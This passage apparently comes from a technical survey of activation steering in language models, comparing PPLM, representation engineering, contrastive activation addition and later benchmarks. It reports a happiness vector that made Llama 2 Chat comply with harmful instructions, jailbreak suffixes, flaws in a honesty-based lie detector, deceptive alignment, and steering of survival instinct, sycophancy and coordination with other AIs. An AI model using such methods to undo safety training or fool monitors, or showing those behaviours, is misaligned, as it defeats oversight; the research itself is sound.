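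The gap is large, but "dishonesty" is a strong word for it. TruthfulQA's false answers are things people often write, and a language model learns to predict what people write, so it may give a popular myth a high probability without anything like an intention to deceive. The result does show that the activations contain information about truth that the output probabilities don't reflect.

The reading vector for honesty correctly classified more than 90% of new examples in which the model had been instructed to be honest or dishonest. Zou and colleagues then built a lie detector that adds up the scores from the middle 20 layers at each token. They tried it on a model playing a student who had thrown away the teacher's gradebook and had to report a grade. The detector responded strongly when the model, under pressure, claimed a B+ instead of the true D-. It also responded, more weakly, when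 the model told the truth. In that case the model had given the letter D a probability of 39.8% and C 37.3%, so it had come close to lying.

The detector also flagged the model when it was only discussing lies, such as when it remarked that a grade wasn't high enough to raise suspicion. A similar detector for immorality responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless passages. Zou and colleagues left a full evaluation to later work, but their examples suggest that the vector tracks the topic of dishonesty as well as the act, which would be a serious flaw in a monitor.

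"Representation Engineering" tested more carefully whether a direction that reads a concept can also control it. It compared several ways of finding a direction for utility, roughly how pleasant a situation is. Logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe, classified situations best, but pushing along its direction barely changed what the model wrote. The difference in means did best overall. Experiments with inference-time intervention had given a similar result a few months earlier.

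### Representation engineering: three kinds of control

The simplest form of control adds the reading vector to the activations. In the examples shown, adding the honesty vector made the model answer truthfully even when it was prompted to lie. When the vector was subtracted, a normally truthful model gave the false answer that the world's highest mountain is in the United States.

A reading vector pushes the activations in the same direction whatever the input. Zou and colleagues suspected that this was a weakness, so they also tried a "contrast vector", which they computed separately for each input. They ran the input through the model once with an instruction to be truthful and once with an instruction to be untruthful, and used the difference between the activations. This takes more than three times as much computation as running the model normally.

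The third option, low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA), moves that cost into training. It attaches small trainable matrices to the attention weights and adjusts them until the model's activations match the ones that the contrast vector would have produced:

$$\mathcal{L}=\bigl\lVert h_{\text{adapted}}-(h_{\text{original}}+\alpha v)\bigr\rVert$$

After training, LoRRA's matrices can be merged into the model's weights, so the steered model runs at normal speed. Madotto and colleagues solved PPLM's speed problem in much the same way in 2020, but they trained their adapters to imitate PPLM's text, whereas LoRRA's matrices are trained to imitate activations.

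All these methods raised the standard TruthfulQA score of Llama 2 Chat:

| Model | No control | Activation addition (variant) | Reading vector | Contrast vector | LoRRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 31.0% | 33.7% | 34.1% | 47.9% | 42.3% |
| 13 billion parameters | 35.9% | 38.8% | 42.4% | 54.0% | 47.5% |

The paper's headline gain of 18.1 percentage points, from 35.9% to 54.0%, came from the contrast vector. The fixed reading vector, which is closest to what most people now mean by a steering vector, raised the same model's score by 6.5 points. Asking the model to be truthful did not help. To keep the test fair, Zou and colleagues took their vectors from a general collection of instructions unrelated to TruthfulQA. Their percentages aren't comparable with the 65.1% for Alpaca, which was based on answers the model wrote itself.

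PPLM had also calculated a new change for each input, which took a lot of compute. The results in 2023 suggest that adapting the change to each input had some value.

### Power, harm and happiness

Zou and colleagues applied the same tools to traits that worry AI safety researchers. In text-based games that record the player's misdeeds, they used LoRRA to make Llama 2 Chat less immoral and less power-seeking. The effects were small. The 7-billion-parameter model's immorality score fell from 100.2 to 93.5 and its power score from 106.2 to 100.0, while its reward from the games hardly changed.

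Protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, improved much more. An attack that appends a string of nonsense to the request left the chat model Vicuna refusing only 16% of harmful instructions. Simply adding a harmfulness vector would make a model suspicious of everything, so Zou and colleagues used a conditional rule:

$$h\leftarrow h+\operatorname{sign}(h^\top v)\,v$$

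The rule pushes the activations further towards whichever of "harmful" or "harmless" they already lean towards. The model's refusals of harmful instructions under attack rose to 83%, while the share of harmless instructions it followed fell from 98% to 92%.

Steering can also undo safety training. Llama 2 Chat refused every instruction in a set of 500 harmful ones, but complied with all of them when Zou and colleagues added a vector for happiness. Dathathri and colleagues had warned that a user could make PPLM's text more toxic by reversing the gradient, whereas the happiness vector sounded benign.

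In a well-controlled experiment on memorised text, Llama 2 completed 89.3% of a set of famous quotations word for word. Subtracting a vector for memorisation reduced this to 47.6%, or to 37.9% with a vector derived from the opening lines of books. When the numbers within each vector were shuffled as a control, the figure stayed above 85%. Subtracting the unshuffled vectors barely harmed the model's knowledge of historical dates.

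### A view from neuroscience

Zou and colleagues drew on a dispute about how to explain cognition in the brain to justify their approach. In what they call the Sherringtonian view, cognition results from specific connections between neurons, and researchers explain it by tracing circuits. In the Hopfieldian view, it results from patterns of activity across large populations of neurons, which researchers can study without knowing how each neuron contributes. Zou and colleagues thought the Sherringtonian view had succeeded with simple mechanisms but struggled with complex ones.

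Zou et al. (2023) likened mechanistic interpretability to the Sherringtonian view in neuroscience, which explains cognition through connections between individual neurons. Tracing a circuit takes much manual work, and they doubted that circuits could fully explain a large network even in principle. Some networks still work well after researchers remove whole layers, which is hard to explain if everything depends on precise connections. They also wrote that representation engineering is not just applied mechanistic interpretability, in the same way that biology is not just applied chemistry.

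The argument supports studying representations in their own right, but it doesn't show that it is safe to ignore the circuits. A better understanding of the mechanism might solve problems like the lie detector's false alarms. The rivalry has also faded. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability for AI safety and includes representation engineering and steering as part of it.

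### Contrastive activation addition

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (December 2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, including Turner, tried to make activation addition more reliable. They argued that the original method didn't work consistently across behaviours or prompts, partly because it used a single pair of prompts, which leaves a lot of noise in the vector.

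Their solution was to average over hundreds of pairs. Each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question with a different answer letter at the end. One question tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang, and asks whether it consents. Answer A accepts the change and answer B refuses it. If $a(q,c)$ is the residual stream at the answer letter for question $q$ with answer $c$, the vector is

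$$v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[a(q_i,c_i^{+})-a(q_i,c_i^{-})\bigr]$$

where $c_i^+$ is the answer that shows the behaviour, $c_i^-$ is the other one, and $N$ is the number of questions. The two texts in a pair differ by one token, so almost everything else cancels out. The letters themselves also leave a trace in the activations, but if A and B stand for the behaviour about equally often, that cancels out too. White had balanced photographs of smiling men and women for the same reason in 2016.

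The program adds the vector at a single layer, at every position after the user's prompt. Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat. Most of the questions came from a set that Anthropic had written to test for dangerous tendencies. The table gives the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, and GPT-4's ratings of how strongly the behaviour appears in free-form answers. Each group of three figures shows the results of subtracting the vector, leaving the model unchanged, and adding the vector, in that order.

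| Behaviour | Multiple choice, 13 billion | Free answers, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20, 0.22, 0.39 | 0.58, 0.26, 0.94 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.45, 0.57, 0.83 | 2.30, 2.82, 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.42, 0.54, 0.78 | 2.60, 3.28, 3.84 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 0.44, 0.49, 0.66 | 0.20, 1.65, 4.38 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28, 0.35, 0.63 | 4.28, 4.75, 5.66 |
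| Sycophancy (flattering the user) | 0.56, 0.63, 0.60 | 0.26, 0.58, 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.56, 0.78, 0.86 | 4.60, 4.62, 4.62 |

Panickssery and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they say that the method steers every behaviour consistently. Most results changed in the intended direction, some by a large amount. But adding the sycophancy vector made the larger model's multiple-choice answers slightly less sycophantic, and the refusal vector had no visible effect on open-ended answers.

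When asked about eating only dessert at every meal, the 7-billion-parameter model called it "a great idea" with twice the sycophancy vector added, and recommended a balanced diet with twice the vector subtracted.

The vectors usually added to the effect of the system prompt, the standing instructions a chat model receives before a conversation. Telling the larger model to be corrigible raised its score from 0.57 to 0.79, and adding the vector as well raised it to 0.93. Training the model on the same questions also worked, but for sycophancy only the vector's effect carried over to open-ended answers. Making a vector took less than five minutes on one graphics processor, while training took ten minutes on two.

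Panickssery and colleagues also describe the damage to the model's general abilities as minimal. They tested the model on exam questions with two possible answers, so guessing would give the right one an average probability of 0.5. Without steering, the average was 0.63. Most vectors barely changed it, but subtracting the hallucination vector lowered it to 0.57, removing almost half of the model's advantage over guessing.

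*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024), which cites the paper under Panickssery's earlier surname, Rimsky, points out that the method adds the same amount whether or not the model already shows the behaviour. The same setting therefore produces different behaviour in different contexts. This criticism applies to any method that adds a fixed vector.

### What the researchers wanted

Nearly everything that controllable text generation had tried to control, such as politeness and toxicity, could be judged by reading the output, which is why methods such as GeDi and DExperts could ignore the model's internals. Deception is harder to judge this way because a good lie looks like an honest answer. Zou and colleagues said they wanted to read and control an AI's "mind", and they were most concerned about deceptive alignment, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims until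 it is powerful enough to pursue its own. For that purpose, reading the model's internals is at least as important as controlling them.

Li and colleagues had a related motive for inference-time intervention. They thought that a model acquires good information about what is true from its training text, but that its outputs don't always reflect this information. When Kenneth Li introduced *Inference-Time Intervention* to alignment researchers, he wrote that language models lack "a good target other than minimizing pretraining loss", and called the method an "initial exploration" towards giving them one.

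Turner's team wanted evidence about how models work. They reasoned that if adding a "Love" vector makes the text more loving, the model must use something along that direction. Giulianelli and colleagues had made the same argument about singular and plural verbs in 2018, so it was new to text steering but not to the study of language models. Turner's team also hoped that steering would let people choose which of a model's goals were active, though they admitted it might only be useful for changing style. By the 2024 revision, they presented the method mainly as a way to bring out abilities that prompting does not. They suggested, for instance, that a model trained on eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians might never write eloquent mathematics when prompted, because none of its training text was both eloquent and mathematical.

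Panickssery and colleagues chose behaviours such as corrigibility and survival instinct because they affect whether people could correct or shut down an AI system. They also proposed using their steering vectors to test safety training. If a small change to the activations brings back a behaviour that training was meant to remove, the behaviour may also return in ordinary use. They thought that a model that kept its trained behaviour under such changes would offer a stronger guarantee of safety, although the guarantee would cover only the directions tested.

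## How far the old and new operations are the same: a mathematical comparison

The researchers of 2023 wanted things that Dathathri and colleagues had not asked for, such as lie detection, but a new purpose doesn't always need new arithmetic. Each method in the table below replaces some vector $h$ inside the model with

$$h'=h+\Delta$$

This shared form alone proves little, because any change fits it if $\Delta$ is defined as the new value minus the old one. The comparison depends on how each method computes $\Delta$ and where it adds it. For DExperts, $h$ stands for the logits.

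| Method | Where $\Delta$ goes | How the method finds $\Delta$ | Data | Fixed or recomputed | Protection for fluency | Extra cost while writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM (2019) | Stored keys and values, all layers | Gradient of an attribute model | Word list or labelled texts | Recomputed for every token | KL penalty, blending with the original output | About 10 times the normal work with 3 updates, 31 times with 10 |
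| DExperts (2021) | Logits | Difference between two tuned models | Texts with and without the attribute | Recomputed for every token | Drops unlikely tokens first | Two more models to run |
| Sentiment offset (2022) | One middle layer, first token | Gradient descent for each sentence, then difference in means | 100 sentences of each kind | Fixed offset, plus a vector for each sentence | Choice of strength | Up to 500 optimisation steps per sentence |
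| Activation addition (2023) | Residual stream, one layer, first few tokens | Difference between two prompts | One pair of prompts | Fixed | Choice of strength | Almost none |
| Inference-time intervention (2023) | Outputs of selected attention heads | Difference in means, or probe weights | Dozens to hundreds of labelled answers | Fixed | Choice of heads and strength | Almost none |
| Reading vector (2023) | Hidden states, several layers | Main direction among paired differences | 5 to 128 pairs | Fixed | Choice of strength | Almost none |
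| Contrastive activation addition (2023) | Residual stream, one layer, after the prompt | Difference in means | Hundreds of pairs | Fixed | Choice of strength | Almost none |

Under certain conditions, PPLM produces the same fixed vector for every token. In those cases it is more like the other methods than its use of gradients and its separate calculation for each token suggest.

### From a gradient to a fixed vector

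Suppose a logistic classifier reads the same vector $h$ that the program is about to change. It computes a score $s=w\cdot h+b$ and turns it into a probability $p=1/(1+e^{-s})$ that the attribute $a$ is present. PPLM's update needs the gradient of $\log p$, which by the chain rule is

$$\nabla_h\log p(a\mid h)=(1-p)\,w$$

The gradient points along $w$ wherever $h$ happens to be, and only its length varies. The factor $1-p$ acts as a brake, since the steps shrink as the classifier becomes surer. In the sentiment experiments, however, PPLM divided each gradient by its own length, which cancels the brake. Every step then adds the same vector, and $m$ steps of size $\alpha$ add up to

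$$\Delta=m\alpha\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

That is a steering vector. A program could work it out once and reuse it for every token.

In *Truth Forest*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) used this derivation to explain their method, which shifts attention heads along the weights of truthfulness probes. They called the method a "low-order approximation of PPLM".

Getting from classifier weights to a difference in means takes one more assumption. Let the activations with the attribute form a cluster around the mean $\mu_+$, and those without it a cluster around $\mu_-$. Suppose that both clusters are Gaussian (bell-shaped) with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. If the two classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

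$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{\mu_+-\mu_-}{\sigma^2}\cdot h+\text{constant}$$

The clusters have the same spread, so the terms in $h^2$ cancel and the ideal classifier has weights $w=(\mu_+-\mu_-)/\sigma^2$, which point along the difference in means. *ODESteer* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives this result for a variance of one. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) adds that one large step ends at the same point as many small ones, because the direction never changes.

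A two-dimensional example shows the agreement in numbers. Let the means be $\mu_+=(2,1)$ and $\mu_-=(0,1)$, with a variance of one in each direction. The ideal classifier has $w=(2,0)$ and $b=-2$. Starting from $h=(0.5,3)$, take three normalised gradient steps of length 0.5:

| Steps taken | $h$ | Probability of the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 3) | 0.27 |
| 1 | (1.0, 3) | 0.50 |
| 2 | (1.5, 3) | 0.73 |
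| 3 | (2.0, 3) | 0.88 |

The total change is $(1.5,0)$, which is 0.75 times the difference in means, $(2,0)$. Adding that multiple in a single step would give the same result without computing a gradient. If the steps were allowed to shrink as the probability rose, they would have lengths of 0.73, 0.39 and 0.23 in the same direction, and the probability would reach 0.84.

### When the directions differ

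The agreement depends on the clusters being round. Suppose instead that the first coordinate has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1, and that the means differ by $(2,1)$. The ideal weights are now

$$w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+-\mu_-)=(0.5,\,1)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, here with 4 and 1 on its diagonal. This vector lies about 37 degrees away from the difference in means. The classifier gives the first coordinate little weight because it is noisy, so a high value there says little about which cluster a point belongs to.

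For example, if $\mu_-$ is at $(0,0)$ and $\mu_+$ is at $(2,1)$, steering from $\mu_-$ by adding the difference in means leads to $\mu_+$, the centre of the examples that have the attribute. Moving along $w$ until the classifier's score is as high as it is at $\mu_+$ leads to $(0.8,1.6)$. The second move is 20% shorter, but it doesn't end where a typical example lies. This is a mild case of the "fooling" that Nguyen and colleagues saw in images.

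This may be why probe weights tend to steer less well. *Inference-Time Intervention* reports a combined score for truthful and informative answers of 30.5% for the unmodified 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Shifting along the probe weights, the version of the method that most resembles PPLM, raised the score to 34.8%, while shifting along the difference in means raised it to 42.3%. A random direction gave 31.2%. The strength of the shift was tuned separately for each direction, so a harder push along the probe weights would not have closed the gap. Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison and got 34.1% for the probe weights and 42.1% for the difference in means.

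The methods of 2023 also give different directions in this example. Zou and colleagues took the main direction of variation among paired differences. If the two members of each pair vary independently, and we ignore the step that scales the differences to equal length, their direction lies about 15 degrees from the difference in means. It tilts towards the noisy coordinate, whereas the probe's direction tilts away from it. With round clusters and enough data, all three methods give the same direction.

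Researchers still use both classifier weights and differences in means, and sometimes mix them. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) takes the direction from a logistic classifier and the length from the gap between the two class means.

### What PPLM actually computes

The derivation assumed that the classifier reads the vector the program changes. Giulianelli and colleagues worked this way in 2018, when they corrected verbs. Dathathri and colleagues did not. Their sentiment classifier reads an average of final-layer vectors, including one for a token that the model hasn't chosen yet, while the changes go into the keys and values of every layer below. The gradient has to travel back through the rest of the network, so for an activation $h$ further down it becomes

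$$\nabla_h\log p=(1-p)\,J(h)^{\top}w$$

Here $J(h)$ is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each number of $h$ on each number the classifier takes as input. The layers in between are nonlinear, so $J$ depends on the text so far. If they were linear, $J$ would be constant and PPLM would still reduce to a fixed vector. Dividing by the gradient's length removes the factor $1-p$, but the gradient's direction still depends on $J$, which is why PPLM needs repeated backward passes.

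When a classifier has three or more classes, the direction of its gradient changes with the class probabilities. The gradient for class $k$ is $w_k-\sum_j p_j w_j$, the weights for that class minus the probability-weighted average of the weights for all classes.

PPLM's word lists don't involve a trained classifier at all, yet their gradient has a familiar shape. Let $o$ be the final vector, let $S$ be the total probability of the listed words, and let each word's output vector be its row in the unembedding matrix. Working through the softmax gives

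$$\nabla_o\log S=(1-S)\,\bigl(\bar u_{\text{listed}}-\bar u_{\text{other}}\bigr)$$

where $\bar u_{\text{listed}}$ and $\bar u_{\text{other}}$ are the average output vectors of the listed words and of all other words, weighted by their current probabilities. So PPLM's topic control contains a difference in means of its own, complete with the same brake. It averages over words in the vocabulary, though, where the later methods average over activations from example texts, and the averages move with every token.

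PPLM's choice to change keys and values also matters. *DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi et al., 2025) proved that adding one fixed vector to every key in an attention head has no effect on its output, because all the query-key scores shift by the same amount and this leaves the softmax unchanged. A fixed vector added to every value is added unchanged to the head's output, because the attention weights sum to one. If PPLM had added the same vectors at every position, it would therefore have been close to inference-time intervention, which shifts the outputs of heads. But PPLM's changes vary by position, so they can also shift the model's attention from some earlier tokens to others.

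The KL penalty has no effect on PPLM's first update, because the divergence is at its minimum before anything has changed, so its gradient is zero. A one-step PPLM would therefore produce the same result without the penalty. From the second update on, the penalty pulls the activations back towards their original values.

PPLM differs in too many ways from difference-in-means methods to count as an early one. In particular, it never subtracts one set of activations from another. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) wrongly treats it as such a method by citing it for "contrastive addition", in which a program computes a vector from the activations of examples with and without a concept.

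### Adding a vector just before the output

Adding a steering vector $\alpha v$ just before the unembedding matrix $W_U$ adds $\alpha W_U v$ to the logits, so steering at that point is a form of logit control.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed this case in a simplified model, with a difference in means for $v$. Since logits are log probabilities up to a constant, $W_U v$ amounts to a difference between average log probabilities. In terms of probabilities,

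$$\tilde P(x)\propto P(x)\left(\frac{G^{+}(x)}{G^{-}(x)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $G^{+}(x)$ is the geometric mean of the model's probabilities for token $x$ after the examples with the attribute, and $G^{-}(x)$ is the same mean for the examples without it. This is the DExperts formula, with one model's average predictions replacing those of the expert and the anti-expert.

Last-layer steering is best seen as a more restricted form of logit control than DExperts. DExperts recomputes its ratio for every token, while a fixed $v$ always gives the same one. The final vector also has far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens, so two separately tuned models can change the scores in ways that no single $v$ can reproduce. Most transformers rescale the final vector before the readout, and if $v$ is added before that step, the size of the bonus depends on the vector it is added to.

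PPLM partly belongs to this group too, because its blended logits, $z+\gamma_{gm}(\tilde z-z)$, follow the DExperts formula, with the altered GPT-2 ($\tilde z$) as the expert and the unaltered one ($z$) as the anti-expert. The blending reduces the alteration's effect on the logits by 5 to 20%.

The formula also explains a failure that old and new methods share. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove for their simplified model that as $\alpha$ rises, most tokens become more probable and then less probable, and tokens unrelated to the target peak earlier. Only the tokens with the highest ratio keep gaining probability, until they have all of it. The researchers found the same rise and fall in tests on real language models. PPLM's potato sample, which collapsed into the word "experiment" at high strength, looks like the same effect.

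None of this carries over exactly to a vector added at a middle layer, because every later layer can respond to it non-linearly. Steering there can do things that a fixed bonus on the logits can't, as Subramani and colleagues found when they moved their sentence vectors from the middle of GPT-2 to the output.

### What the later methods changed

By 2023, researchers had already added vectors to the hidden states of frozen models and used linear classifiers to choose those vectors. A reader of the PPLM paper could have written down the probe-weight version of inference-time intervention without much further thought, by moving the classifier to the attention head and taking a single step. Steering by a difference in means also requires dropping the classifier. Larsen and colleagues had already done this with images, and the sentiment experiment of 2022 did it too, though it still used gradient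 descent.

The 2023 methods removed the backward pass, and most of their vectors don't depend on the user's text. *Inference-Time Intervention* goes furthest, adding the same vector at every position. That vector can therefore be written into the model's bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its output anyway. This turns a change to the activations into a change to the weights, which adds no computation when the model runs. A version of Llama 2 edited this way has been released. PPLM's $\Delta$ can't be stored in a fixed bias because it depends on the text.

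The new methods could also use one direction both to detect a concept and to produce it. Torop and colleagues point out that a classifier with the difference in means as its weights, and the midpoint between the means as its threshold, assigns each activation to the nearer mean. The steering vector therefore also works as a detector, with no further training. PPLM's sentiment classifier could have served as a detector too, but it uses the direction $w$ in the final layer, while PPLM steers by adding $J^{\top}w$ to the keys and values, which is a different vector in a different space. White had already used a single vector both to detect and to produce smiles in 2016, so the new part was doing this inside a language model and for concepts such as honesty.

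Some recent work has gone back to recomputing the direction. Zhao and colleagues fit a logistic classifier to non-linear features of the activations, then take several normalised gradient steps, recomputing the direction at each one. This is PPLM's inner loop with the classifier moved to the layer being changed, so it needs no backward pass through the language model. The benefit over a fixed vector seems modest. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* reports that Zhao and colleagues' method beat contrastive activation addition by 1.5 to 2 percentage points on truthful and informative answers for three models, and lost to it by 5.8 points on a fourth.

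## Experiments that test old and new methods

Experiments are needed to show whether old or new operations steer a model better, since the mathematics shows only where they coincide. Turner and colleagues compared activation addition with FUDGE, Yang and Klein's 2021 method of reweighting output probabilities, in two successive versions of their paper. They claimed state-of-the-art results in the first version and withdrew the claim in the second.

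### A claim made and withdrawn

In the October 2024 version, the team steered Meta's OPT (6.7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion). One test used 1,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts and measured how toxic the continuations were. The other used 1,000 film reviews and measured how often the model switched to the opposite sentiment. For most of the rival methods, the team copied results from earlier papers. Besides FUDGE, the main rival was PREADD, a 2023 method that runs a model with and without an extra instruction and exaggerates or reverses the difference between the two sets of logits.

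In the table, lower is better for toxicity and higher is better for sentiment. The figures in brackets are perplexities, which should be low.

| Method | Toxicity | Positive to negative | Negative to positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, no steering | 0.134 (8.9) | 0.175 (9.0) | 0.445 (9.4) |
| OPT, activation addition | 0.112 (13.8) | 0.432 (24.2) | 0.564 (21.0) |
| OPT, prompting | 0.200 (54.3) | 0.307 (53.5) | 0.365 (50.9) |
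| FUDGE | 0.128 (22.1) | 0.532 (25.1) | 0.551 (22.7) |
| OPT, PREADD (best variant) | 0.122 (56.6) | 0.631 (68.4) | 0.624 (67.1) |
| Llama 3, no steering | 0.114 (6.3) | 0.138 (5.8) | 0.417 (6.1) |
| Llama 3, activation addition | 0.108 (6.7) | 0.268 (8.6) | 0.669 (15.2) |

On OPT, activation addition had the lowest toxicity, 8% below PREADD. But prompting appears to raise OPT's perplexity from about 9 to 54, which a short instruction is very unlikely to do. The copied figures came from runs with different sampling settings, so the fluency comparison means little and the toxicity comparison isn't much more reliable. Turner and colleagues also left out a 2022 method with a reported toxicity of 0.043 because they couldn't reproduce its result and considered its perplexity of 54.6 too high for practical use, though they kept PREADD, whose perplexity was 56.6.

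The sentiment claim was even weaker. Activation addition's record score for turning negative text positive, 0.669, came from Llama 3, while PREADD's 0.624 came from OPT. On OPT, activation addition scored only 0.564. In the other direction, FUDGE beat activation addition by 0.532 to 0.432 with almost the same perplexity, yet the paper says that only one method, a different one, beat activation addition, at a large cost in fluency.

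Turner and colleagues then prepared a version for the ICLR 2025 conference in which every method steers the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They doubled the number of openings to 2,000 and added a second toxicity test with text from /pol/, a notoriously abusive 4chan board. The figures for the rival methods are new, though Turner and colleagues don't say who ran those methods. The strongest rival was language model arithmetic, a 2024 method that combines the outputs of several models and here also uses a classifier.

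| Method | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Toxicity, /pol/ | Positive to negative | Negative to positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.127 (16.0) | 0.323 (19.3) | 0.207 (17.2) | 0.200 (18.5) |
| Activation addition | 0.101 (20.4) | 0.305 (48.0) | 0.395 (29.2) | 0.349 (29.3) |
| FUDGE | 0.103 (16.2) | 0.269 (20.5) | 0.367 (17.9) | 0.302 (19.8) |
| PREADD | 0.099 (16.7) | 0.234 (19.3) | 0.420 (19.3) | 0.339 (19.1) |
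| Language model arithmetic with classifier | 0.090 (16.1) | 0.205 (18.7) | 0.471 (17.0) | 0.459 (17.5) |

Turner and colleagues now concede in the abstract that activation addition "does not achieve SOTA". They explain that stronger methods had appeared since their first claim, and that the /pol/ results showed their method didn't win consistently across datasets. This can only be part of the explanation, because FUDGE and PREADD were already in the first table. For those two methods, Turner and colleagues replaced figures copied from earlier papers with new results, all on Llama 3. PREADD's perplexity when turning positive text negative dropped from 68.4 to 19.3, barely above that of the unsteered model, and its supposed fluency problem disappeared.

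Activation addition did better than FUDGE on sentiment, about as well on the first toxicity test and clearly worse on the second. Its text was less fluent than FUDGE's in all four tests. These results do not support Dathathri and colleagues' 2019 conclusion that shifting a model's internal states works better than shifting its outputs, because the method that scored best on every measure works on the outputs.

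Activation addition has the advantage of needing no training. For the toxicity tests it needed only one pair of words, "love" and "hate", while FUDGE needs a trained predictor. PREADD also needs no training, so this advantage isn't unique to methods that work inside the network.

Neither table includes PPLM, GeDi or DExperts. The results also don't establish indirectly that activation addition outperforms PPLM. FUDGE beat PPLM in 2021, but that comparison tested topic control on GPT-2, while these tables cover toxicity and sentiment on Llama 3. A method's rank can change from one attribute to the next, as it did here between FUDGE and activation addition.

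### AxBench: steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, tested a much wider range of methods on 500 concepts. They used the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, and took the concepts from existing descriptions of features inside it. The steered model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer. Another language model then gave the answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

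$$\text{score}=\frac{3}{\frac{1}{c}+\frac{1}{i}+\frac{1}{f}}$$

An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5 overall. If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero, so a method gets no credit for repeating the concept until the text becomes incoherent, or for producing a good answer that leaves the concept out.

| Method | Average score, out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained change to the activations) | 0.741 |
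| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained rank-one vector) | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.127 |
| Probe weights | 0.098 |

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, and a user can turn up any of them. Wu and colleagues were mainly interested in how poorly it performed, but the familiar steering vectors did badly too. Difference in means, the best of the 2023 vectors, scored about a quarter as high as asking the model to include the concept. Probe weights steered worse than difference in means, as they had in the 2023 experiments.

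ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, also adds a single direction to the activations. It uses gradient descent to find a direction that makes the model more likely to write text containing the concept. This closed almost half the gap between difference in means and prompting. Turner's team had presented doing without optimisation as the advance over the steering vectors of 2022, and AxBench indicates how much steering performance that loses. LoReFT, which came second overall, also changes activations, though Wu and colleagues group it with fine-tuning. The benchmark is therefore evidence against steering with vectors that were not trained for it, but much weaker evidence against intervening in activations in general.

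Prompting also improved far more with model size. Its score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma to 1.07 on the larger one, while ReFT-r1's did not improve. Prompting wasn't a serious alternative to PPLM in 2019, because GPT-2 wasn't trained to follow instructions and a user who wanted cheerful text couldn't just ask for it.

Prompting doesn't always outperform steering, and the term covers several techniques. Zou and colleagues found that asking Llama 2 Chat to be truthful did not improve its TruthfulQA score. Chen and colleagues found that prompts containing worked examples raised the first LLaMA model's share of truthful and informative answers from 32.4% to 45.9%, while inference-time intervention raised it to 40.2%. Combining the examples with inference-time intervention gave 48.2%, and combining them with Truth Forest, the team's own steering method, gave 57.5%. Steering for truthfulness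 may therefore be most useful when added to a good prompt.

### When a vector pushes the wrong way

A steering method can score well on average and still fail on many inputs. In 2024, Daniel Tan and colleagues examined contrastive activation addition example by example and found that on some inputs, which they called "anti-steerable", the vector reduced the behaviour it was meant to increase. Some behaviours hardly responded to steering, and vectors often worked less well when the prompt changed. That November, *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, warned that many steering methods "often fail to generalize outside their specific training setup".

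Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tried to explain why steering sometimes fails. They steered the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat towards 36 behaviours, using 250 multiple-choice questions to build each vector and 500 others to test it. For each test question, they compared the logits of the two possible answers with and without steering. On average, steering made the intended answer more likely, but on about a third of the questions it made that answer less likely. For individual behaviours, this share ranged from 3% to 50%.

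The training examples partly predict this. When the activation differences that go into a vector all point roughly the same way, their average represents something they share, but when they are scattered, it may describe none of them well. Braun and colleagues found that vectors had larger effects and fewer reversals when they were built from well-aligned differences, and also when the examples with and without the behaviour formed well-separated clusters along the line between their means. Someone could therefore check a vector before using it, with only the activations used to make it.

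They also built vectors for the same behaviour from seven styles of prompt. The vectors worked about equally well but pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. A similarity of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, so some pairs were nearly at right angles. This makes it risky to speak of *the* direction for a behaviour. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis on the same experiments, Braun (2025) argues that steering is unreliable because a single fixed vector is often too crude an approximation of how the model represents a behaviour. That is plausible, but well-aligned differences only predict success, and neither work tests whether a more flexible method would succeed on the behaviours that were hardest to steer.

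The PPLM paper (Dathathri and colleagues) had already reported uneven control. Its results varied widely by topic, and steering toward clickbait slightly lowered the success rate. But the paper counted successes over whole sets of passages, which can't show how often steering made a particular passage worse. Later work added the rate of reversals for individual inputs and a way to predict it.

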